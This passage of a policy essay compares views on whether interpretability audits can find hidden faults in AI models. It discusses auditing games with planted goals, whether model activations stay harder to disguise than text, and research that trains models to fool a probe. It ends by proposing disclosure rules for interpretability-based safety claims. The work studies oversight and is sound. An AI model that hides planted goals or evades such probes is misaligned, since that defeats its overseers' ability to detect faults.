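The sharpest factual dispute is between Amodei, who thinks reliable scans are achievable within years, and Hendrycks and Hiscott, who think the detailed approach will probably never work. More auditing games with planted goals will not settle it, since both sides can accept that researchers sometimes find what other researchers planted. A better test would be to give auditors an older model with a serious fault that its developer discovered only after release, and see whether they could find it without being told about the incident. Apollo disagrees with Barez and colleagues about how long activations will remain harder to disguise than text. Researchers could study this by training models to fool a probe. They would have to determine task by task whether a simple model can replace a complicated one.

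Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. Amodei treats the speed of AI progress as a reason to spend more on a promising but unproven method. Hendrycks and Hiscott would spend the money on approaches they consider more likely to work in time. Apollo would have companies accept some security risk and expense so that outsiders can check their claims. Rudin would put the burden on anyone who wants to use an opaque model for an important decision.

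None of them proposes a law requiring every frontier developer to carry out mechanistic interpretability. They are right not to, because current methods often miss planted behaviours and there is little agreement on what a competent audit involves. Companies could satisfy such a law by reporting that they found nothing, which might wrongly reassure the public.

A disclosure rule would be easier to justify. A developer that cites evidence from a model's internals to support a safety claim should have to publish which parts of the model it examined and how often its method missed faults researchers had planted. Giving outside evaluators the same access would let them check those figures. The EU can already demand a model's weights, so it could examine a model even if its developer had chosen not to.
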